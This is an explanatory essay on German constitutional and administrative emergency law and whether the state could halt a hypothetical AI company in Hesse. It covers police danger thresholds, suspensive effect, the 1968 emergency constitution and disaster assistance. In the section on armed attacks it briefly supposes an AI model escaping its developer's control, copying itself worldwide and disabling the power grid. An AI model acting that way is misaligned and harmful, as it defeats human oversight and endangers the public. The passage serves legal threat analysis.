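# Emergency powers under the German Basic Law and whether they could stop an AI developer

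## How German law lets the state stop a company

The Basic Law (Grundgesetz), Germany's constitution, took effect in West Germany in 1949 and has covered the whole country since 1990. It contains no general emergency power. Its drafters deliberately left out the one that Article 48 of the Weimar constitution of 1919 had given the president. The Basic Law's emergency articles, most of them from 1968, cover war, threats to the constitutional order, natural disasters and grave accidents. For everything else, German officials rely on ordinary law, which consists of police law and many specialised statutes that each give an authority powers over one kind of hazard, such as infection, nuclear energy or gas supply.

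Wollenschläger points out in *Pandemiebekämpfung und Gewaltenteilung* that the Basic Law has no emergency clause, general or specific, for health crises, so governments have to manage them within the normal constitutional order. Kingreen (2020) goes further in *Das Studium des Verfassungsrechts in der Pandemie*, arguing that no sentence of the Basic Law limits its rules to normal times and that the executive's duty to obey the law (Article 20(3)) holds unconditionally. Both were writing about the pandemic, but their reasoning also applies to AI. A government convinced that an AI developer was about to cause a catastrophe would still need a statute that allowed it to act.

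### An example company

A hypothetical company serves as the test case for every power that German law offers. It is a GmbH, a German limited liability company, owned by a foreign parent. It rents space in a data centre in Hesse, the state around Frankfurt, trains a large AI model there and sells access to it online.

Officials who feared this company's model might want to stop the training run, forbid the release of the finished model, or switch off a service that customers already use. These are different legal tasks. During training, the model is unfinished and has harmed nobody, so officials have to argue from a forecast. But the run takes place in one building, on machines the local authorities can easily reach. Before release, people can test the model, so the evidence should be better, but the parent company abroad may already have a copy. Once the service is running, harm may be visible,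 but a shutdown also disrupts every customer who has built something on the model.

### Who may act, and under which statute

Germany divides state power between the Federation and its sixteen states, the Länder (singular Land). Under Articles 30 and 70, the Länder act and legislate unless the Basic Law gives a subject to the Federation. General police law is therefore Land law, and the police who could enter the data centre answer to the government of Hesse. The subjects on which the Federation can legislate include economic matters and nuclear energy.

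Under Article 83, the Länder normally carry out federal statutes as well as their own, using their own officials. But the Federation can also set up its own authorities, such as the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the main market surveillance authority for AI. In a few fields, including nuclear energy, the Länder act on the Federation's behalf and must follow its instructions. Outside these exceptions, a chancellor can ask the Frankfurt police for help but cannot give them orders.

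The executive may restrict rights only where an act of parliament authorises it, a rule known as the statutory basis requirement (Vorbehalt des Gesetzes). A cabinet decision is not enough, however urgent the matter. But the authorisation can be broad. Police acts usually contain a general clause, a provision that authorises "necessary measures" against a danger without listing them.

Two further rules limit how much lawmaking power parliament can hand to the executive. Parliament must decide essential matters itself, especially those that seriously affect basic rights. Article 80 lets the government issue ordinances, which are rules with the force of law, only where an act of parliament specifies the content, purpose and extent of that power. Wollenschläger traces these limits partly to the Weimar Republic, where the executive legislated far too freely, and partly to the merits of parliamentary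 procedure, in which debate is public and the opposition takes part.

According to Wollenschläger, how precise the act has to be depends on the subject. The deeper the intrusion into basic rights, the more parliament has to spell out. But where the facts are complex or change quickly, the Federal Constitutional Court accepts looser wording, because a ministry can update an ordinance faster than parliament can amend an act. The court has also held that parliament doesn't have to decide everything, since some decisions belong with the body best equipped to make them.

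A power to halt AI training runs would intrude deeply, which is a reason to put detailed rules in the act itself, but AI changes faster than most subjects, which is a reason to leave details to ordinances. An act that named the hazard and the permitted orders could probably leave technical thresholds, such as the amount of computing power that brings a model under the rules, to an ordinance. An act that let the government do whatever was necessary against dangerous technology would be much harder to defend.

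### What rights the company has

Basic rights protect companies as well as people. Article 19(3), in the English of the Deutscher Bundestag's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (2012), extends them to "domestic artificial persons" as far as the nature of each right permits. Whether a company is domestic depends on where its management actually sits. The example company qualifies because it is a GmbH run from Germany, even though its owner is foreign. If a head office on another continent made every real decision, the government's lawyers could argue that the company was not domestic. The parent, if based outside the EU, can invoke procedural guarantees such as the right to a hearing, but not the freedoms discussed below.

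The most obvious right at stake is occupational freedom under Article 12, which Kingreen applies to pandemic bans and restrictions on businesses. Since a 1958 judgment about pharmacies, the Constitutional Court has distinguished rules on how people practise an occupation from barriers that keep them out of it. Reasonable public-interest grounds can justify rules on practice, but barriers to entry need far weightier grounds. An order against a single release concerns the practice of the business, while a ban on anybody training large models would come closer to a barrier to entry.

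Article 14 protects property, including the company's hardware and at least some of its rights in the model. A shutdown order restricts how the company uses what it owns. Expropriation, where the state takes property for a public purpose, requires a statute that also specifies the compensation.

Article 5(3) also protects freedom of research, and it has no limitation clause. The state can restrict research only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as life and health, and it still needs a statute to do so. Under the Constitutional Court's 1973 test, an activity counts as research if it is a serious and planned attempt to find the truth. Experiments with new training methods would seem to pass. A commercial training run meant only to produce next year's product may not, and selling access to the resulting model is clearly business. The company's constitutional position may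 therefore be strongest during training, when there is the least evidence against it.

None of these rights is absolute. German lawyers ask three questions in a fixed order, which Kingreen also follows: whether the right covers the activity, whether the state has interfered with the right, and whether the interference is justified. Most cases depend on the third question, and specifically on the proportionality test, which has four steps.

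1. The state must pursue a legitimate aim. Protecting lives is plainly one.
2. The measure must be suitable, which means only that it helps. If the parent could restart the same run abroad next week, a stop in Hesse might still pass because it gains time, though a judge would want to know what the time was for.
3. The measure must be necessary. It fails if something milder would work equally well, for instance outside testing before release, or blocking one dangerous kind of request instead of the whole service.
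4. The burden must be in reasonable proportion to the benefit. Two weeks' pause for tests is easier to defend here than an order to delete the model.

### Danger, risk and suspicion

In police law, a danger (Gefahr) is a situation that is sufficiently likely to cause harm soon if nothing is done. The harm must be to something the law protects, such as life, health, property or the working of state institutions. Officials judge the likelihood from what they can know at the time. If a careful official would have made the same forecast, an order based on that judgment stays lawful even if it later turns out that no harm would have occurred.

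The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability that officials have to show for it to count as "sufficient". The standard is roughly probability multiplied by damage, so a small chance of many deaths weighs as much as a large chance of a broken window, though judges do not calculate it that way. A harm that is merely conceivable is not a danger, no matter how large.

German courts have considered a case in which the feared harm was the end of the world. A German woman feared that experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Her case failed in the administrative courts in 2008, and on 18 February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint because she had not substantiated it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the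 judges as writing that she had offered no "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. The overwhelming scientific opinion was that the experiments posed no danger.

She was a citizen trying to make the state act, whereas the example company would be resisting a state order. Still, her case suggests that an official who wanted to halt a training run would have to explain to a court which ability of the model could lead to which harm, and how. The size of the possible catastrophe would not be enough. This standard is demanding, but an official could perhaps meet it, because scientists are far more divided about advanced AI than they were about black holes at CERN.

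Risk is a possibility of harm that falls below the threshold for danger, often because nobody can assign it a usable probability. General police powers do not cover risk, but Parliament can legislate against it as a precaution, as it has done in nuclear law.

Suspected danger (Gefahrenverdacht) falls between the two. Officials have facts that point to a danger, but they know they lack important information. They may then investigate, and sometimes halt the activity while they do, but a suspicion alone does not allow them to ban it permanently. In July 2002 the Federal Administrative Court ruled on a Lower Saxony ordinance that restricted certain dog breeds as dangerous. The court held that there was at most a suspicion of danger, because science had not established that breed alone makes a dog dangerous, and that parliament had to decide on precautions against a suspicion.

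Much of the worry about advanced AI would probably fall into the same category. Tests may show that a model can do alarming things in a laboratory without showing that harm is likely soon. By the reasoning in the dog case, such results would support an inspection and perhaps a short pause, but hardly a lasting ban under general police law.

### When an order takes effect

If an authority has a statutory basis for ordering the company to stop and does so, the company can file an objection with the authority and then sue for annulment. Authorities can in principle enforce even unlawful orders (Durner 2021, *Vorläufiger und vorbeugender Rechtsschutz*). But under section 80(1) of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an admissible objection or lawsuit normally blocks enforcement, which lawyers call suspensive effect.

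The order can stay suspended for a long time. Under the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (2026), current as of 23 April 2026, the company has a month to object and, if the authority rejects the objection, another month to sue. The suspension then continues until the order becomes final or, if the company loses at first instance, until three months after the deadline for giving reasons for an appeal. A training run of a few months could easily finish before the suspension ends.

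An authority that needs to act quickly therefore needs immediate enforcement, so that the company must obey even while it challenges the order. Section 80(2) allows this in several ways. Urgent orders by police officers bind immediately. Parliament can remove suspensive effect by statute for a whole class of orders. The authority can also specially order immediate enforcement in the public interest, but it must justify the urgency in writing. If delay would be dangerous, the authority can label its step an emergency measure, which exempts it only from giving that written justification. This is about the closest that everyday administrative law comes to an emergency power.

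A practice case from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck (2026) describes a typical situation in which a local public-order authority gives the owner of a hall three days to clear it out and orders immediate enforcement. Suing does not suspend the order in such a case. The owner can instead make an urgent application under section 80(5), even before filing the lawsuit. The court can restore suspensive effect in whole or in part, attach conditions or a time limit, and direct the authority to reverse any enforcement it has already carried out. In urgent cases the presiding judge can decide alone.

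Judges who hear such an application look briefly at whether the order is likely to be lawful and weigh the consequences of waiting. The balance would differ for each of the three orders officials might want. A company that pauses a training run loses time and still pays rent, but it can usually resume from a saved state. If the company published the model for anyone to download, no later judgment could undo the release, which is a strong argument for keeping a release ban in force until the main hearing. The company has a stronger case against the shutdown of a running service, since customers who leave during a long shutdown may never return.

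Courts need time to decide even an urgent application, so they sometimes issue a short holding order until they have read the file. Such an order could let the example company keep its servers on for a few more days. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Siebten Gesetzes zur Änderung der Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung und anderer Gesetze* (2026), a government bill of 2 September, would add these holding orders to the code and leave the basic rule and its exceptions in section 80(1) and (2) unchanged. Experts at a committee hearing on 14 October broadly welcomed the bill's aims, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anhörung zur Reform der Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung* (2026).

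### Four questions for every power

Whether a given power would reach the example company comes down to four questions.

- What triggers it? A police officer needs a danger, whereas some constitutional powers need a vote in parliament.
- Who holds it? The answer may be a town's public-order office, a Land ministry or a federal agency, and they differ a good deal in how much they know about AI.
- What does it allow? A power to seal a building could end a training run in Hesse and do nothing about a copy of the model abroad.
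- What have the courts said? Broad wording can shrink considerably once somebody sues.

EU law, which takes precedence over German law where the two conflict, can change any of the answers.

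## The 1968 emergency constitution: war and the state of tension

The articles that parliament added in 1968 are the closest thing the Basic Law has to a general emergency power. They regulate in great detail what the state may do when war comes or seems likely. No German parliament has ever activated them, so lawyers have hardly any practice to study and rely on the legislative history and commentaries.

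### The gap in the constitution of 1949

Under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, the president could take whatever measures he thought necessary against a serious threat to public safety and order. He could send in the armed forces and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech, assembly and property. He could therefore have closed the example company by decree. Starski, a constitutional lawyer, describes the threshold for using the article as very low and the powers as nearly absolute, and says it was used more than 250 times between the wars. From 1930, chancellors without a majority governed largely through presidential decrees. On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, President Hindenburg used the article at Hitler's request to suspend all seven rights.

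The drafters of 1949 wanted no such provisions. They could also do without them, because the United States, Britain and France still held final authority in West Germany. In the Occupation Statute of 12 May 1949, the three powers reserved the right to take back full authority if they considered that essential for security or for democratic government (Hillgruber 2021, *Die Notstandsverfassung von 1968*).

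A treaty that took effect in 1955 dropped this general reservation. The Allies kept only the rights that protected their troops in West Germany, and those would lapse once German authorities had similar powers, including the ability to deal with serious public disorder. The country therefore needed emergency legislation to become fully sovereign.

German officials had found the Allied rights convenient. In 1963 it emerged that the domestic intelligence service, which had no legal power to open letters or tap telephones, had been asking the Allies to do so since 1956, even in cases unrelated to Allied security. Hillgruber regards the 1968 amendment as a large gain for the rule of law because it replaced practically unlimited foreign powers with German ones that parliament had defined.

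### How the drafts narrowed

Interior minister Gerhard Schröder, a Christian Democrat unrelated to the later chancellor of the same name, presented the first draft in 1960. It provided for a single state of emergency, whatever the kind of danger, which the Bundestag (the elected parliament) would declare. The government could then have issued ordinances in place of statutes and restricted several basic rights, including occupational freedom, beyond the usual limits. Schröder called an emergency "the hour of the executive". All the parliamentary groups rejected the draft, mainly because it sidelined parliament. A government could have used this draft against an AI developer more easily than any later version.

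His successor, Hermann Höcherl, tried again in 1962 with separate rules for external danger, internal danger and disasters. He added a small emergency parliament and allowed government decrees only when there was no time for anything else. The Bundestag's Legal Affairs Committee then spent 38 sessions on the text and strengthened the emergency parliament further, but the Social Democrats, whose votes were needed for a two-thirds majority, withheld them before the 1965 election. Paul Lücke, interior minister in a coalition of Christian and Social Democrats that had the necessary majority, made the third attempt in 1967. His draft gave the executive no power to issue decrees.

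The Legal Affairs Committee also changed how the government could raise the country's readiness before a war. The government had planned to ask the emergency parliament for permission. Lenz (1968), in *Schriftlicher Bericht des Rechtsausschusses*, reported for the committee that this was incompatible with the Bundestag's role, since a parliament that can still meet has to control the government itself. The committee instead wrote Article 80a, which introduced the state of tension. The Bundestag passed the 17th amendment on 30 May 1968, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments, approved it unanimously in June.

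### The opponents and Hillgruber's verdict

Outside parliament, trade unions, students and intellectuals had fought the emergency laws for years. Many argued that a government with emergency powers would sooner or later produce an emergency in which to use them. The lawyer Jürgen Seifert called the laws enabling acts with a time fuse, because they gave the executive its powers in advance and left open the date of their use. He was referring to the Enabling Act of 1933, which had given Hitler the power to legislate. The philosopher Karl Jaspers feared that a single act could one day establish a dictatorship. The unions expected governments to use compulsory service to break strikes.

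The government's secrecy made matters worse. In May 1966 East Germany published emergency decrees that officials in Bonn had drafted and hidden, and the West German government still refused to disclose all of them. In May 1968 protesters marched on Bonn.

Hillgruber admits that the early drafts gave the executive too much power and defined it too loosely, but he credits the Social Democrats and the committee work with the improvements and describes the protest movement's contribution as purely destructive. His main argument is that refusing to regulate emergencies does not prevent them, and that when one arrives, officials will act anyway under an unwritten emergency law that has no limits.

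That argument is persuasive, but his verdict on the opposition looks too harsh. By his own account, parliament tried to reassure the unions by adding a sentence to Article 9(3) that forbids using emergency powers against strikes over pay and working conditions. Ulrich K. Preuß, a law professor who had joined the protests as a student, later conceded that the laws had turned out "relatively harmless" and said the resistance deserved some of the credit.

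Starski cites the constitutional scholar Konrad Hesse among critics who made the opposite complaint, that the 1968 text was too complicated and too narrow to be of much use in a real crisis. Its narrowness makes it hard to apply to AI, because with each draft parliament removed loose wording that a later government might have stretched to cover a danger nobody had thought of in the 1960s.

### Four ways to activate emergency law

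The amendment created four steps that differ in seriousness and in who decides. *Das Notstandsrecht im Lichte des Krieges in der Ukraine*, a 2023 paper by parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes them as a system of graduated escalation.

| Step | What it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| State of defence, Article 115a | An armed attack on federal territory, or an imminent one | The Bundestag, at the government's request, with two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of its members; the Bundesrat must consent |
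| State of tension, Article 80a(1) | International tension that could well lead to an armed attack | The Bundestag, with two thirds of the votes cast |
| Release of single statutes, Article 80a(1) | A similar conflict, perhaps a somewhat milder one | The Bundestag, with a simple majority of the votes cast (two thirds for certain labour duties) |
| Alliance clause, Article 80a(3) | A decision by an international body within an alliance such as NATO | The federal government, by consenting to that decision |

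Only the state of defence changes how the Federation itself works. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, the Joint Committee can declare the state of defence. If the country is attacked and neither body can act in time, the state of defence counts as declared from the moment the attack began.

The Joint Committee (Article 53a) is the emergency parliament of the earlier drafts. *Funktionsweise des Parlaments in Kriegszeiten* (2025), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, gives its present size as 48: 32 members of the Bundestag, in proportion to the strength of the parliamentary groups, and one Bundesrat member for each of the sixteen Länder. Federal ministers may not sit on it. In peacetime its only right is to be informed of the government's plans for a war. Even in wartime it takes over only after finding, by a two-thirds majority, that the Bundestag cannot meet in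 time or lacks a quorum. It can then pass statutes, but it cannot amend the Basic Law, and its statutes expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends.

Two other articles would matter more for the example company. Under Article 115c, the Federation can legislate on subjects that normally belong to the Länder, including police law, if the Bundesrat agrees. It can also depart provisionally from the usual rules on compensation for expropriation. Article 115d speeds up urgent government bills by sending them to both chambers at the same time for joint debate. A federal statute on dangerous computer systems, with powers to enter and close a data centre, would still be new legislation, but it could pass very quickly.

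In a state of defence, the federal government can use the federal police throughout the country under Article 115f. It can also give instructions to the governments of the Länder and, if it considers the matter urgent, directly to their authorities, so it could order the Frankfurt police to go to the data centre. But Article 115f only changes who commands the officers. The officers would still need a statutory power to force the company to stop its servers, and the company would still have its basic rights and access to the courts.

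### Tension, single statutes and the alliance clause

The Basic Law does not define the state of tension. Lenz described it in 1968 as heightened international tension that requires greater readiness for defence. In their 2025 paper, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste add that the conflict must have a considerable probability of leading to an armed attack on Germany. The declaration makes a body of dormant defence legislation applicable at once. Under Article 87a(3), the armed forces may then also protect civilian sites and direct traffic where their defence mission requires it, and may help the police guard other civilian sites.

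The Bundestag can also release individual dormant statutes without declaring a full state of tension. The research service calls this the quiet variant of the state of tension. It lets parliament add powers one at a time as a conflict builds, and for most statutes a simple majority is enough. Commentators disagree about whether the Bundestag could release every dormant statute one by one, and so reach the same result as a state of tension without the two-thirds vote.

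The dispute now matters in practice, because in the 2025 election the AfD on the right and Die Linke on the left together won slightly more than a third of the seats. Graf von Kielmansegg (2026), in *Der Verteidigungsfall und sein Vorhof*, warns that the political fringes could now block a two-thirds majority, and considers the problem unsolved in constitutional law and in politics. He thinks a party ban could be part of an answer. A government that had to act quickly would therefore have good reason to begin with single statutes.

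The alliance clause requires no initial vote in the Bundestag. If NATO's council takes a decision and the federal cabinet consents, the cabinet can apply dormant emergency statutes, although the measures that restrict basic rights most severely still need parliament's approval. The Bundestag can demand an end to measures taken under the clause at any time by a majority of its members. NATO's decision alone has no effect inside Germany. When the alliance invoked its mutual defence clause on 2 October 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, Germany did not activate any of its emergency statutes.

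### What the securing laws would allow

The dormant statutes are known as securing laws (Sicherstellungsgesetze) or, informally, drawer laws. Parliament passed them in the ordinary way and they are in force, but they have no effect on citizens or companies until one of the four steps releases them. They cover things a country at war may run short of, such as food, transport, labour and industrial goods.

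The closest fit for an AI developer is the Economic Security Act (Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz) of 1965. It is meant to secure the goods and services needed for defence, including supplies for the civilian population as well as the armed forces. The government can issue ordinances on how firms produce, deliver and use industrial goods, and on certain services, but it must limit them to what is indispensable. Lenz lists section 5(2) no. 3 of the act among the provisions that the government could previously activate on its own. The committee wanted parliament to decide instead.

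Redirecting computing power would probably fall within this purpose. Suppose an attack had destroyed several data centres, and the armed forces and hospitals were short of processors. An ordinance could give them priority, and the example company would have to make room for them in Hesse. The drafters of 1965 had factories in mind, and a court would have to decide whether the act covers rented servers and time on them. The government would have a decent case, since servers are plainly equipment that a business uses to produce something. It might also use the Federal Requisition Act, also listed by Lenz, which lets authorities demand the use of private property for defence.

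The securing laws exist to keep supplies flowing, and closing a data centre because its model is dangerous would serve no supply purpose. Article 80 ties every ordinance to the purpose that parliament wrote into the act, so a court would probably strike down such an order. A government might invent a shortage of processors to interrupt a training run, but the company's lawyers would ask who had received the processors and what for.

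Even a genuine reallocation would do little to reduce the danger. The company would lose its machines for a while but keep the half-trained model, which it could finish later or send to its parent company abroad.

The labour rules have the same orientation. Under Article 12a(6), parliament can pass a statute that lets the state forbid people to leave jobs that matter for defence or for the protection of civilians. Officials could use such a statute to require an engineer to stay at a data centre that the armed forces depended on, but not to order her to stop working there.

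### What counts as an armed attack

Article 115a requires an attack on the federal territory by armed force (*mit Waffengewalt*), or the imminent threat of one. In their 2023 paper, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste read this to mean that the attack must destabilise the state so severely that it endangers the state's existence.

**A cyberattack by a foreign state.** The 1968 wording suggests tanks and aircraft, but commentators usually look beyond it. Humanistische Union's *Das Friedensgebot des Grundgesetzes* ties the Basic Law's concept of defence to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which also presupposes an "armed attack". On that reading, changes in international law carry over into the constitution. In 2021 the German government took the view that a cyber operation can be an armed attack under international law if its scale and effects match those of a conventional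 one.

A foreign army that shut down the power grid and the waterworks for weeks and killed thousands of people without firing a shot could therefore probably trigger Article 115a. A foreign intelligence service could not trigger it by stealing the example company's model, or by encrypting a ministry's files and demanding money. The Bundestag would have to judge the wide range of cases between these extremes for itself. It would also have to be reasonably sure who was responsible, which investigators often need months to establish.

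**An attack by an AI system with no state behind it.** If a model escaped its developer's control, copied itself to servers around the world and began to disable the German grid, the effects could be as grave as those of a military attack. Article 115a does not require the attacker to be a state, and NATO's 2001 decision was a response to an attack by terrorists, so the government's lawyers would have some basis for arguing that the article applies.

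They would have difficulty with the line between external and internal emergencies, which Starski draws by whether the emergency originates outside or inside the country. If the system ran on the machines in Hesse, the emergency would be internal, and Articles 35, 91 and 87a(4) would apply instead. If it ran abroad, the answer would be disputed. Starski reports a continuing debate over whether a state of tension must involve a conflict between states, though the prevailing view still treats it as a preliminary stage of war. The commentator Otto Depenheuer goes further than most and would apply Article 80a to internal emergencies too. A German government facing such an attack might well rely on these minority positions, and a court might well let it, but only after the catastrophe had begun.

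The constitution gives officials the least power in the case where they would most want it, when some experts think the model the example company is training may become uncontrollable but nothing has happened yet. Article 115a allows for forecasts, since an imminent attack is enough, and the Bundestag has some freedom in judging what is imminent. But the forecast must be of an armed attack. A private company's training run is not an armed attack, and the possibility that the finished model might someday do something comparable is too remote to count as imminent.

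The state of tension doesn't apply either, because Germany's relations with a foreign power haven't deteriorated. They might if another government regarded the model as a threat and said it was prepared to destroy the data centre. The Bundestag could then consider declaring a state of tension, which would, among other things, allow German soldiers to guard the data centre.

No provision of the Basic Law settles whether its rules on external emergencies are exhaustive, and von Lewinski notes that constitutional lawyers disagree. It is therefore unclear whether officials could claim an unwritten power for a danger that nobody foresaw in 1968. The history counts against such a power. According to Lenz, the emergency constitution was meant to make recourse to unwritten constitutional principles unnecessary, and Hillgruber defends it for the same reason. If a government could still fall back on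 unwritten powers whenever the written ones proved too narrow, the work of the 1960s would have been largely pointless.

### The drone debate of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, after drones had repeatedly entered the airspace of European countries, the Christian Democratic security politician Roderich Kiesewetter called for a state of tension. According to osna.fm's *Germany Considers "State of Tension" Response to Drone Incursions*, he wanted the armed forces to be able to counter drones immediately, over critical infrastructure as well as over their own bases. The proposal made some legal sense, since a state of tension gives soldiers wider powers to protect civilian sites. But he would have had to persuade two thirds of the Bundestag that the flights could well lead to an armed attack on Germany.

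Die Linke im Bundestag took the opposite position in *Drohnenabwehr in Deutschland* (27 November 2025), demanding a clear separation between police work and national defence. The group wanted soldiers to act inside Germany only against drones clearly identified as military, or where the rules on assistance to other authorities plainly allowed it. It said anything further would require an amendment to the Basic Law. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) drew on the 1968 history to argue for a middle course, in which the armed forces would protect military sites from reconnaissance drones and the police of the Länder would protect civilian sites.

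The government chose ordinary legislation. The Bundesregierung's *Strengthening drone defence* describes how the government began a comprehensive reform of the Federal Police Act on 8 October 2025 and how the Bundestag also passed amendments to the Aviation Security Act.

The threat became much more concrete in August 2026, when investigators found a drone with an explosive device at Leipzig/Halle airport and interior minister Alexander Dobrindt spoke of a "hybrid" attack scenario (Express, *Anschlagsszenario*, 2026). By 25 August, investigators had found three drones (taz, *Attacke auf Leipziger Flughafen*, 2026).

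In a motion of 20 August, the Green group in the Bundestag complained that the government had not reacted decisively and warned that the Kremlin might take this as encouragement to escalate (Grüne Bundestagsfraktion 2026). The Greens wanted security policy to treat drones as a threat to internal security, not only as a military one. The government saw no need even for formal consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which allies can request when they feel threatened. It had nevertheless discussed the attempted attack with its allies, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Konsequenzen aus Anschlagversuch am Flughafen Leipzig/Halle* (2026).

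The government has tried to move powers out of the emergency constitution. On 12 October, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Reserve der Bundeswehr stärken* (2026) summarised a bill that would let the government call up more reservists without a state of tension or defence. Ministers have reason to prefer this route. A declaration would alarm the public and signal escalation to other countries, and it might fail in the Bundestag, which would be worse than not asking. Explosive drones at an airport did not lead to a state of tension, so an unfinished AI model in Hesse is very unlikely to do so.

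### The result for the example company

In peacetime, none of these articles applies to the company. It has not attacked anyone, and even a well-founded fear about its model does not meet the conditions of Article 115a or Article 80a.

If Germany were at war or close to it for some other reason, the company would be more exposed. Once the Bundestag had released the Economic Security Act for use by a simple majority vote, the government could probably take the company's computing power for defence purposes, which could interrupt a training run or slow down a running service. It would have no comparable way to forbid the publication of a finished model, because publishing a file uses almost none of the resources that the securing laws let the state allocate. To stop the model because of what it might do, parliament would have to pass a new statute, which it could do unusually fast in a state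 of defence.

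## Disaster assistance and internal emergency: Articles 35, 91 and 87a

Three other provisions of the Basic Law cover emergencies that begin inside Germany. Article 35 deals with natural disasters and grave accidents, Article 91 with threats to the state or its democratic order, and Article 87a(4) with the use of soldiers against such threats. These would be the obvious provisions to consult if an AI system in a German data centre got out of control, but most of their text is about which government may send which forces where.

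### Who asks and who sends

Article 35(1) requires all federal and Land authorities to help one another. This includes the armed forces, which can lend equipment or specialists without an emergency. However, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) held that soldiers need express permission in the Basic Law once they act as a means of enforcement, which includes using their presence to threaten or intimidate. Army programmers could therefore help a grid operator repair its control systems at the operator's request, but Article 35(1) would not allow them to force their way into the example company's server room.

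Under Article 35(2), a Land can call in the Federal Police if its own police cannot deal with a particularly serious threat to public security, or could do so only with great difficulty. After a natural disaster or an especially grave accident, it can also request police from other Länder, staff from other authorities, and soldiers.

Article 35(3) lets the federal government act without a request when a disaster or accident endangers more than one Land. It can send the Federal Police and soldiers to support the local police, and it can instruct Land governments to lend their officers to other Länder. This instruction covers only lending, so the government could not use it to make Hesse send its own police into a data centre in Frankfurt. The Bundesrat can end the federal measures at any time, and the government must end them as soon as the danger has passed.

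The drafters of 1968 had in mind the storm surge that broke the dykes in Hamburg in February 1962 and killed more than 300 people in the city. Helmut Schmidt, the senator in charge of the police and later chancellor, called in German and allied soldiers, who rescued people with boats and helicopters. At the time, the Basic Law had no provision for using soldiers inside the country, even in an emergency.

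Article 35 closed that gap. The Bundestag's Legal Affairs Committee gave modest examples of what soldiers might do under it, such as cordoning off property and directing traffic. The government's draft had covered disasters and political unrest in a single article. The committee separated the two, partly to avoid any suspicion that the government wanted to use disaster relief as a pretext for fighting an uprising.

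### A plane over Frankfurt

Hijacked aircraft first led the courts to examine Article 35 closely. On 5 January 2003 an armed man seized a sports plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could phone the United States. The police cleared the city centre while two fighter jets tracked the plane. After about half an hour it was clear that he was confused and acting alone. He made the call, landed and did not resist arrest.

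Parliament responded to this incident and to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. Section 14(1) allowed soldiers to force an aircraft off its course, make it land, threaten to use force or fire warning shots. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order them to shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it.

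Six people who often travelled by air successfully challenged section 14(3). The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) rests partly on human dignity, which Article 1 makes inviolable. The court reasoned that a state that killed innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects. It had no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one with only the attackers on board. But it also held that Article 35 did not allow soldiers to use military weapons at all, so section 14(3) was void in every case.

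Bavaria and Hesse had brought a separate case against the rest of the act. It went to the court's other chamber, the Second Senate, which disagreed with several of the First Senate's views. When the senates disagree, the judges of both have to settle the question together as the Plenary. The Plenary's decision of 3 July 2012 is now the leading authority on Article 35.

The Plenary reversed the absolute ban on military weapons. Article 35(3) refers to countering a danger effectively, and the judges saw no reason to exclude the only equipment that might work, as long as the government used it as a last resort. They acknowledged that the drafters had been thinking of the Hamburg flood, but held that this did not limit the article to floods. This also helps the case for applying Article 35 to AI, since a danger is not excluded merely because nobody had imagined it in 1968.

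Justice Reinhard Gaier dissented on the use of military weapons. He accused his colleagues of amending the constitution themselves after a government proposal to do so had failed to win a two-thirds majority. The drafters had given the decision to the whole cabinet, which takes time to meet, so Gaier inferred that they had in mind floods that develop over hours or days, and not attacks that only a fighter jet could stop within minutes. This is a good argument, and it would apply equally to a cyberattack by AI agents that spread within minutes.

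### How large the harm must be, and how close

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 February 2006* (2006) defines an especially grave accident as damage on a major scale that particularly affects the public and results from human wrongdoing or technical deficiencies. Its examples are a grave air or railway accident, an accident in a nuclear power plant, and a power failure that affects essential services. In 2012 the Plenary added that the event must be of catastrophic proportions. An event does not qualify merely because a Land's police cannot cope with it.

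An accident under Article 35 can be deliberate. The First Senate found nothing in the text or the legislative history to exclude intentional harm, and noted that the defence ministry had taken the same view since 1973. The Plenary agreed but excluded political conflict. Danger from a demonstrating crowd, for example, is not an especially grave accident. To fight insurgents, the government must meet the stricter conditions of Article 87a(4) and may not rely on Article 35 instead.

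The court is equally strict about timing. The Plenary ruled that the government may use soldiers only once the accident has begun. The government need not wait for the damage to occur if catastrophic harm will "in all probability" follow soon unless somebody intervenes.

Under ordinary police law, the greater the possible harm, the less probable it has to be to count as a danger. The court's formula for Article 35 leaves little room for this, because it requires both catastrophic harm and near certainty. A ten per cent chance of a disaster that would kill a million people might well be a danger under police law, but it would not be enough to deploy soldiers under Article 35.

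### Why the whole cabinet must decide

Section 13(3) of the Aviation Security Act allowed the defence minister to decide alone, after consulting the interior minister, if the cabinet could not act in time. The First Senate objected in 2006 that there would hardly ever be time for a cabinet decision when an aircraft was hijacked, so the minister would almost always decide alone.

The Plenary took the same view. Article 35(3) gives the decision to "the Federal Government", which under Article 62 means the chancellor and the ministers together. Even in urgent cases, they cannot delegate it and parliament cannot reassign it by statute. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore declared the minister's emergency power void in its order of 20 March 2013 and upheld the other provisions under review.

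Under earlier case law, cabinet ministers can vote in writing without meeting, as long as all of them know about the proposal and have the chance to take part. Even so, a larger emergency can, oddly, require a slower procedure. If an emergency stays within one Land, the cabinet does not have to decide, because Article 35(2) does not specify who in the federal government answers the Land's request. If it spreads to a second Land and the federal government wants to act on its own initiative, the full cabinet must decide. An AI system that disrupted infrastructure throughout the country would probably fall under the slower procedure from the start.

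### The drone amendment of 2026

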